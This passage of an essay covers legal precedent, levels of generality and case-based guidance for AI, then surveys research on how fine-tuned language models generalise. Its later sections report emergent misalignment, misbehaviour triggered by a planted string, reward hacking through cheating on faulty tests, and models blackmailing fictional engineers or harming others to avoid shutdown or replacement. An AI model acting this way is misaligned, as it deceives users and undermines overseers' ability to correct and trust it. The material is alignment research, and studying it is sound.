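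Mullins suggests that related cases can limit such rewriting. Suppose another assistance dog was unrestrained but had its own ticket, and its owner also won because it was an assistance animal. A court could restrict the first ruling to restrained dogs and the second to dogs with tickets. But if it had to give both cases the same new reason, it couldn't use either restriction, since the first dog had no ticket and the second was unrestrained. The more varied the cases in which courts have applied a reason, the harder that reason is to narrow. Mullins leans towards treating the use of a shared reason as a matter of coherence rather than a strict legal requirement, so a determined court could still rewrite the cases one at a time.

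### How general is a precedent?

Even a court that wants to follow a precedent has to decide how broadly to describe it. In one British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held that the manufacturer could be liable even though she had no contract with the company. The precedent might cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can injure someone if its maker is careless.

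This choice can also change what the formal models require. Suppose the second dog is off its leash but trained to stay beside its owner. The dog lacks the factor if it is defined as "restrained", but if it is defined as "under control", both dogs have it and the passenger must win even under the result model.

Justice Antonin Scalia made a well-known attempt to settle the question of generality in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989). Michael H. claimed to be the biological father of a child whose mother was married to another man, and California law denied him parental rights. Justice William Brennan thought earlier decisions protected the relationship between parent and child. Scalia asked why the category should be parenthood rather than, say, family relationships or emotional attachments in general. He proposed, in the sixth footnote of his opinion, to use "the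 most specific level at which a relevant tradition" protects the claimed right or denies it protection. He found that tradition denied protection to natural fathers in Michael H.'s position, and Michael H. lost the case.

Cook's *Footnote 6* (1991) called the footnote perhaps the most comprehensive attempt to define the limits of *substantive due process*, the doctrine under which American courts protect some rights that the Constitution doesn't list. But only Chief Justice William Rehnquist joined the footnote. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, with Justice Anthony Kennedy, agreed with the rest of the opinion but noted that the Court had sometimes described traditions more generally.

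In *Levels of Generality in the Definition of Rights*, Tribe and Dorf (1990) argue that Scalia's method hides value judgments instead of avoiding them. Judges still have to choose which traditions count and how to describe them. Virginia's early law on religious freedom, for instance, expressed Thomas Jefferson's Enlightenment ideals, but much of its support came from religious dissenters who wanted to protect their own churches.

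They also argue that specificity can't be measured on a single scale. Three facts about Michael H. seem relevant: he was the natural father, the mother was married to someone else, and he had a long but intermittent relationship with the mother and the child. Probably no tradition covers all three, so a judge has to leave one out. Scalia left out the relationship and considered fathers of children conceived in adultery, while Brennan left out the adultery and considered fathers who have helped to raise their children. Neither category contains the other, so neither is more specific. Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest reference class fails for John Smith in the same way.

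Tribe and Dorf instead propose that judges generalise from the facts that earlier opinions treated as essential. This resembles the reason model and has the same weakness, which is that courts often don't say clearly which facts were essential. But it gives a later judge something to argue from besides personal preference. A group that decides cases by vote could make the method easier to apply by recording its reasons along with the results.

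### Guiding AI systems with decided cases

People who disagree about principles can often agree about a particular case, which makes precedents attractive for guiding AI systems. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares language models to judges because both must apply past material to situations nobody foresaw. He argues that developers should combine written principles with decided cases, as courts do.

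The first proposals appeared in 2023. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how to build a collection of cases for a chatbot and try out parts of the process on legal advice. They began with 33 *seed cases*, many of them questions from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data and shows ads asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

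Twenty legal experts then met in six workshops to discuss which facts determine the right kind of response. For the game company, they named its location, whether children were among its users, the type of data, the terms of service and the advertisers' own data collection. These *dimensions* work like factors, except that they don't have to favour one side.

GPT-4 then wrote variations along each dimension. In three versions of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data, collect it separately, or collect it and share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate five kinds of response to each case, from refusing to answer to giving specific legal facts, and correct cases that make no sense. The variations show whether changing one fact changes the verdict, which unrelated questions might not show. Feng and colleagues propose this process but don't test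 whether the resulting collection of cases improves a chatbot's answers.

Chen and Zhang (2023) tested the use of precedents in *Case Law Grounding*. Their method finds past cases whose text is similar to the new one. A person or a language model then marks each as a precedent or not applicable, and the decisions in the chosen precedents determine the result. The model looks up the cases when it decides, so the method needs no further training.

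They compared this method with written guidelines on two tasks. In one, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. In the other, they rated how toxic social media posts were, with the aim of matching the ratings of two groups of people with different experiences of toxic content. The study had 95 participants, and the method retrieved 15 past cases for each decision. The table, from the version published in 2025, shows how much more accurate decisions were with precedents than with guidelines, in percentage points.

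| Group whose decisions were the target | Human decisions | Language model decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People who had seen toxic content but not been its target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| People who had seen it and been its target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit's Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

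After reading the past cases, the human participants also gave their own final verdicts, which did not have to follow those cases. In the first four groups, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. The improvement therefore came from making the precedents binding, since seeing examples was not enough. The pattern was reversed in AmItheAsshole, where free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's tolerance of ambiguous posts may explain the difference.

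Accuracy here means agreement with the group's earlier decisions or ratings. The results show that precedents help reproduce a group's existing standards, including any bias in them, but not that the decisions were good.

The method gives each new case its own context, made up of the past cases that someone accepts as precedents. Choosing how many cases to retrieve therefore raises the same problem as choosing between fine and coarse contexts. Retrieving very few cases gave unpredictable results. Accuracy levelled off at three to five cases in some groups but was still rising at ten in the Games community, and Chen and Zhang found no number that suited every group.

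To save effort, they asked participants whether a past case applied but not why. Distinguishing a past case therefore sets no priority among reasons for the next decision, and two participants can reject the same precedent for incompatible reasons without anyone noticing. The method uses the outcomes of past cases but, unlike Horty's courts, doesn't build up an ordering of reasons.

More recent formal work could help check for such inconsistencies. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) treats the outputs of a program that predicts or makes legal decisions as claims that can be tested against precedents. An auditor could use the same idea to check whether an assistant had been gentler in a case with stronger reasons for bluntness than in one with weaker reasons. But the auditor would first need an agreed list of factors, which Chen and Zhang's method was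 designed to do without.

### Who chooses the factors and the first cases

In the case repository, researchers chose the seed cases, legal experts chose the dimensions, and GPT-4 wrote most of the variations before the public rated anything. If nobody names a dimension, GPT-4 writes no cases that vary it, and the ratings can't show that it matters. The experts were lawyers and two law students from the United States and Britain. They may well have thought of the facts that change the legal answer, but they might have missed facts that change what a worried person needs to hear. The public could help fill such gaps by adding details to cases, but only to cases based on the researchers' seed cases.

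The order of the cases can matter as much as the choice of factors. Suppose three people decide the dog cases by majority vote. The first thinks being an assistance animal always outweighs the safety risk, the second thinks it does only if the animal is restrained, and the third thinks it never does.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained assistance dog | Passenger | Passenger | Airline | Passenger |
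| Unrestrained assistance dog | Passenger | Airline | Airline | Airline |

If the restrained dog comes first and the group records "assistance animal" as its reason, the reason model requires the group to let the unrestrained dog on board too, although two of the three people object. If the unrestrained dog comes first, the airline wins because of the safety risk. The passenger can still win the second case, because restraint and being an assistance animal together outweigh the risk. Someone who wants all assistance animals on board would therefore do better to present the restrained dog first, much as lawyers pick sympathetic test cases.

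The result model avoids this problem if the same people decide every case. Suppose each person is consistent, so that anyone who favours the passenger in one case also favours the passenger in every stronger case. The passenger then never loses votes when the case gets stronger, so the majority's decisions are consistent too. Reasons are harder to combine than results, because people in the majority may vote the same way for different reasons.

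### When precedents come from groups that disagree

This guarantee disappears when different groups decide different cases. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example of two decisions that conflict even under the result model. The second case is stronger for the plaintiff than the first, but only the first plaintiff wins. Courts can often resolve such conflicts through their hierarchy, and *When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds the court and time of each decision to the formal model for this purpose. Online communities usually have no higher court. Chen and Zhang kept each group's precedents separate, which works for a moderator who serves one community but not for an assistant that must give everyone the same answer.

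If a developer pooled the precedents instead, a community could gain influence just by contributing more cases. Suppose 60% of the relevant precedents come from a community that removes a certain kind of comment and 40% from one that keeps it. If the system draws 15 precedents at random for each comment and follows the majority, it removes such comments about 79% of the time, so identical comments could get different verdicts.

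Priorities from different groups can also form a cycle without directly contradicting each other. One group might rank safety risk above restraint, a second restraint above failing to warn the airline, a third failing to warn the airline above being an assistance animal, and a fourth being an assistance animal above safety risk. No two groups have compared the same pair of reasons, so all four decisions are consistent under the reason model. But like the majority preferences in a Condorcet cycle, the priorities can't be combined into a single ranking.

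A group can reduce these problems by recording only reasons that a majority accepts. In the dog example, two of the three people agree that restraint and being an assistance animal *together* outweigh the safety risk, but only one thinks that being an assistance animal is enough by itself. If the group records the narrower reason, the majority can still decide the case of the unrestrained dog as it wishes. But narrow reasons settle few new cases, so the group has to vote more often.

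## How language models generalise policies learned in particular situations

Developers can build a system that looks up past decisions and applies them directly, but they more often *fine-tune* a language model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. The model then applies what it learned to cases that nobody has decided. The examples don't mark where a context ends, so a model taught to be blunt in code review may be blunt only there, may also be blunt in conversations about grief, or may not be blunt in kinds of code review that the examples left out.

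### What the examples leave open

Language models can learn different policies from the same examples, depending on how earlier training explained those examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining an assistant's preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by the value of affordable things, and the other's by the value of American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant states these preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

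Features that accompany training examples, such as instructions, also affect how a model generalises. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. Both habits spread to ordinary conversation. When the researchers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of every training example and left it out during testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction had accounted for the Spanish in the examples but not for the capitals.

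### Emergent misalignment

Behaviour learned in one situation can also spread much further than a habit of style. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the assistant didn't mention. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly or calling for the eradication of humanity. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning.

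Two control datasets help to explain the result. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code and changed only the apparent reason for it, by having the user request it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, recount the original hypothesis that insecure code written for a class doesn't require a malicious author.

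The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found it after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Good advice on the same subjects didn't cause it, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also caused misalignment. Tan and colleagues got a milder version from harmless examples in which an assistant professed odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos.

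Most researchers measure the effect by asking a short list of questions many times and having another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They then count the coherent answers that score below 30 for alignment. The resulting rate depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-offs, and it can mistake a damaged model for a malicious one. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, instead measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on 3,202 test items. They removed any item on the subject of the fine-tuning and compared each model with itself before training. If a behaviour's rate was $r$ before and $r'$ after, its shift is

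$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 60% to 80% gives a shift of 0.5, while a rise from 0 to 20% gives only 0.2. The measure therefore makes deception look dramatic, because the models' rates of deception already stood between 46% and 70%.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relation to model size. Qwen's result may reflect its unusual architecture, much of which the fine-tuning method leaves untouched. How far a lesson spreads therefore depends on the model and the training method as well as the data. Models fine-tuned on the insecure-code dataset averaged 0.00 on the original eight questions, but their discrimination scores shifted by an average of 0.18, which those questions alone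 would have missed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

A model can also learn to misbehave only when a cue is present. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 requests that contained an unusual string of characters and were answered with insecure code, and another 6,000 that lacked the string and were answered with secure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the string was present and good answers when it wasn't.

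Dubiński and colleagues found that models pick up such cues even when nobody plants them. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, a remedy developers had proposed. They then asked the eight questions with and without an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. They also tested the teaching dataset with questions framed as material for a class.

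| Training | Misaligned answers to plain questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% (Python template) |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% (Python template) |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | At most 2.1% | 43.3% (Python template) |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | Near zero | 0.41% (Python template) |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% (class material) |

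The teaching control was therefore less clean than it first looked, at least for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o stayed at 0.3% with the same cue.

In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After training on these recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

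The harmless examples helped the models learn to distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones, but the models relied on surface features to do so. They grouped a question about making money with coding because of how the answer had to be formatted. A sensible person dividing situations into contexts would not have grouped them this way.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues traced the misalignment to components of GPT-4o's internal activity that correspond to kinds of character. One, which they call a "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar components in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Strengthening a single component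 led to misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text associated with these components and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

On this account, a model has learned from its early training what villains are like, and insecure code is something a villain would write. Fine-tuning on such code strengthens the whole character, because that is an easy way to make the training examples more likely. The 2026 paper *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* cites work by Soligo and colleagues arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. The model's existing associations also affect which questions it gives misaligned answers to. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's representations of particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how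 aligned its answers to them would be afterwards.

Some researchers doubt that the change is so deep. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect depended on the good examples having responses of a different length. When lengths were matched, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 200 harmless examples fully removed misalignment on their tests, but the results with the Python template give another reason to doubt that such repairs are complete. Domingues and colleagues note that each explanation rests on different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet tested them against one another.

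### Training prompts that supply a reason

Tan and colleagues proposed *inoculation prompting* to stop an unwanted trait learned in training from generalising to other situations. Developers include a sentence in the training examples that asks for the trait, as in the Spanish experiment, and leave it out when people use the model. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example, GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. A sentence explaining that the model's code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similar sentence that mentioned writing code without mentioning errors did not.

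Their explanation is that training changes a model only as much as needed to make the examples likely. If the prompt already makes insecure code likely, there is less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. The teaching control would work for the same reason, since asking for insecure code also makes it likely. Riché and Warncke, cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), attribute part of the effect to the mere presence of a fixed prompt. The model can associate the behaviour with that prompt, so some of the behaviour may return when the prompt is used again.

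Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Including the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. But using the same prompt after training raised the rate to nearly 100%, and in some runs even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters restored the Hitler persona.

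Training a model on its own responses helps somewhat. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When the training prompt was repeated, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had written the wrong answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had written them. Prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt had no effect when the wrong answers were its own. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites evidence that inoculation protects only partially against *reward hacking*, or scoring well on a task without really doing it.

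Telling a model why a behaviour is acceptable seems to limit the behaviour's spread to other situations better when the reason accompanies the training examples than when it is taught beforehand as a general lesson. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave a model coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also became more willing to blackmail people and frame a colleague in simulated workplaces. A prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented the spread. They then tried to teach the same idea in advance, using about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model spoke favourably of cheating and defended that view in debate, but after learning to cheat it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had seen no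 documents.

Li and colleagues' documents about cheese did change what the model learned later. Jose and Stastny explain the difference by saying that the cheese documents created a new association, while their own had to override an existing one between cheating and bad character. When they used documents to link cheating with unrelated ethical views, the model did adopt those views after it learned to cheat. Inoculation isn't fully reliable either, since another team tried to reproduce its effect on reward hacking and found no measurable benefit.

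### Lessons that don't reach far enough

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe the opposite failure. Anthropic had used mostly ordinary conversations to train its Claude 4 models to behave well. In tests where the models worked as *agents*, using software tools on their own, they sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the safety training did not fully cover situations outside familiar conversations, so the models fell back on what their early training had taught them about AI, much of it probably from science fiction.

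Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave, in situations like those in the tests, reduced its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved correctly in both sets of examples, so the larger reduction came from including its reasons.

A much less similar dataset, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma without using any tools, did as well with far less text. The quality of the explanations again mattered most. Misalignment rose to 19% if the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary conversations, even though the assistant had no use for them, also helped its good behaviour carry over to agents. This suggests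 the models had partly treated the absence of tools as a mark of the context in which they should behave well.

Training a model on close copies of a test can hide a failure to generalise without fixing it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such copies.

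### Rules or judgment

In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that clear rules are predictable, that violations of them are easy to spot, and that it is hard to argue a model out of following them. They keep a few absolute prohibitions for these reasons. But they generally prefer judgment, because rules can't cover every situation and because a model may learn something broader about itself from a narrow rule. For example, a model that has to follow the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" even when this doesn't help the person might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to, and act that way in other situations.

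Emergent misalignment makes this worry plausible, but an unnecessary referral to a therapist is very different from sabotaged code. None of the experiments above tested a well-meant rule of this kind.

OpenAI has relied more on explicit policies. In *deliberative alignment*, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, developers train a model on examples in which it reasons through the relevant written policy before answering. The model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. OpenAI reported that this made models harder to trick into harmful answers, reduced refusals of harmless requests, and improved behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. A written policy also gives outsiders something to check the model's reasoning against.

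Li and colleagues compared the approaches on tests in which agents could do harm to avoid being replaced. With neither approach, the misalignment rate was 68% for Qwen2.5-32B and 54% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning based on the first stage of deliberative alignment reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. Using documents to teach the models a specification with explanations before fine-tuning reduced them to 5% and 7%. The comparison left out deliberative alignment's second stage, reinforcement learning. With enough examples, the two approaches did equally well on Qwen3-32B.

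They also compared three specifications that shared five core rules. One contained only those rules, another added many subrules, and the third added explanations about as long as the subrules. Both additions reduced misalignment. The table shows how often the models' reasoning twisted a rule to justify a harmful act.

| Specification | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
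| Five rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Explanations did best here, but more detailed rules helped too, so the results count against bare rules more than against rules in general.

Both kinds of document are hard to apply where their principles conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will save 50%. The researchers scored twelve models' answers from 0 to 6 on how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models disagreed strongly on more than 70,000 requests.

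They then checked five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. All five broke the spec on 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where their answers differed strongly. When very different answers all break a specification, it may allow no acceptable answer, and the researchers did find principles that contradicted each other. In other cases, very different answers all passed, so the text gave little guidance about which was better. The three language models that judged compliance agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, often because they interpreted the same principle differently. The requests were designed to be difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Only OpenAI had published a specification detailed enough to test, and the results can't show whether a document based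 on judgment would have done better.

The two companies' documents have since moved closer together. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI organises its guidance around five values and asks for good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. A new section explains how models should use context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Such examples don't establish where the boundary between two contexts lies, because they are all far from it. OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs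 Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that fitting a model to people's preferences can't solve the problem of carrying values between contexts. When annotators compare two responses, they usually judge how good each is *as* something, such as an attempt to follow the user's instructions, rather than how good it is overall or for the user's life as a whole. In a narrow context such as buying groceries or solving maths homework, people can generally say how much one value matters against another, and a single score can represent their judgments well. But those trade-offs are specific to that context. Someone who weighs price against quality when buying groceries hasn't said how to weigh them when choosing a surgeon. A score fitted to grocery choices will still produce a number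 for a surgeon, but the data don't support that number.

Pitis and colleagues give the model the context as an input, but they consider this only a partial solution. It solves several narrow problems and combines the answers. This may be good enough for systems with limited capabilities, but a more capable system could have an incentive to steer people into the contexts where it scores better.

Their alternative is to align each system with norms suited to its social role. A tutor should meet the standards of a good tutor, and a general assistant those of a good assistant, even when a particular user would prefer something else. The people affected should negotiate these standards, which can differ between systems. A role gives the model a reason that covers unforeseen cases. For example, a good tutor doesn't hand over the answers to a take-home exam, even if no annotator has compared responses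 to such a request.

The proposal works best for systems with narrow roles. A general assistant's role includes both code review and conversations about grief, so the standard of a good assistant doesn't by itself determine how blunt to be in either. People would have to agree on more specific norms, and to do that they would again have to decide how to divide situations. Developers would still have to teach the norms to a model, which can learn a norm too broadly or too narrowly, just as it can a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and a research agenda, not a trained system, so how well models would generalise role-based norms is still unknown.

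### When a decision made per context goes into training

In the blunt-or-gentle example, the ten people chose bluntness in code review and gentleness in grief. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on examples of both, and the assistant ends up blunt in a fraction $x$ of conversations about grief and gentle in a fraction $y$ of code reviews. With equal weights, the number of the 20 judgments it satisfies is on average

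$$15 - 8x - 2y.$$

A policy of gentleness everywhere satisfies 13. If the assistant is blunt in more than a quarter of conversations about grief, the single policy would have served the group better, even if the assistant handled every code review correctly. Bluntness that spreads into conversations about grief reduces satisfaction four times as much as gentleness that spreads into code review, because opinion on grief is more lopsided. A developer who can't prevent both should work harder on preventing bluntness in conversations about grief.

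The votes also don't record people's reasons, the information the model most needs in order to generalise. The six people who wanted blunt code reviews may have had different reasons, but the examples would be the same, as they were with the cheeses. The experiments with Claude and Qwen support adding an explanation, but someone has to choose it, and that choice, which nobody voted on, affects how the assistant treats a bereaved programmer or a novice. The group could vote on the explanation too instead of leaving it to the developer, although a majority for blunt reviews doesn't guarantee a majority for any one reason.

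Testing the trained assistant on typical code reviews and typical conversations about grief would catch only the most obvious failures. The results with Python templates and fishing trips suggest also testing cases that include features of the other context, such as a mourner who pastes in the code for a memorial website, or a programmer who mentions a funeral while asking about a bug. The group would first have to say which context those cases belong to.
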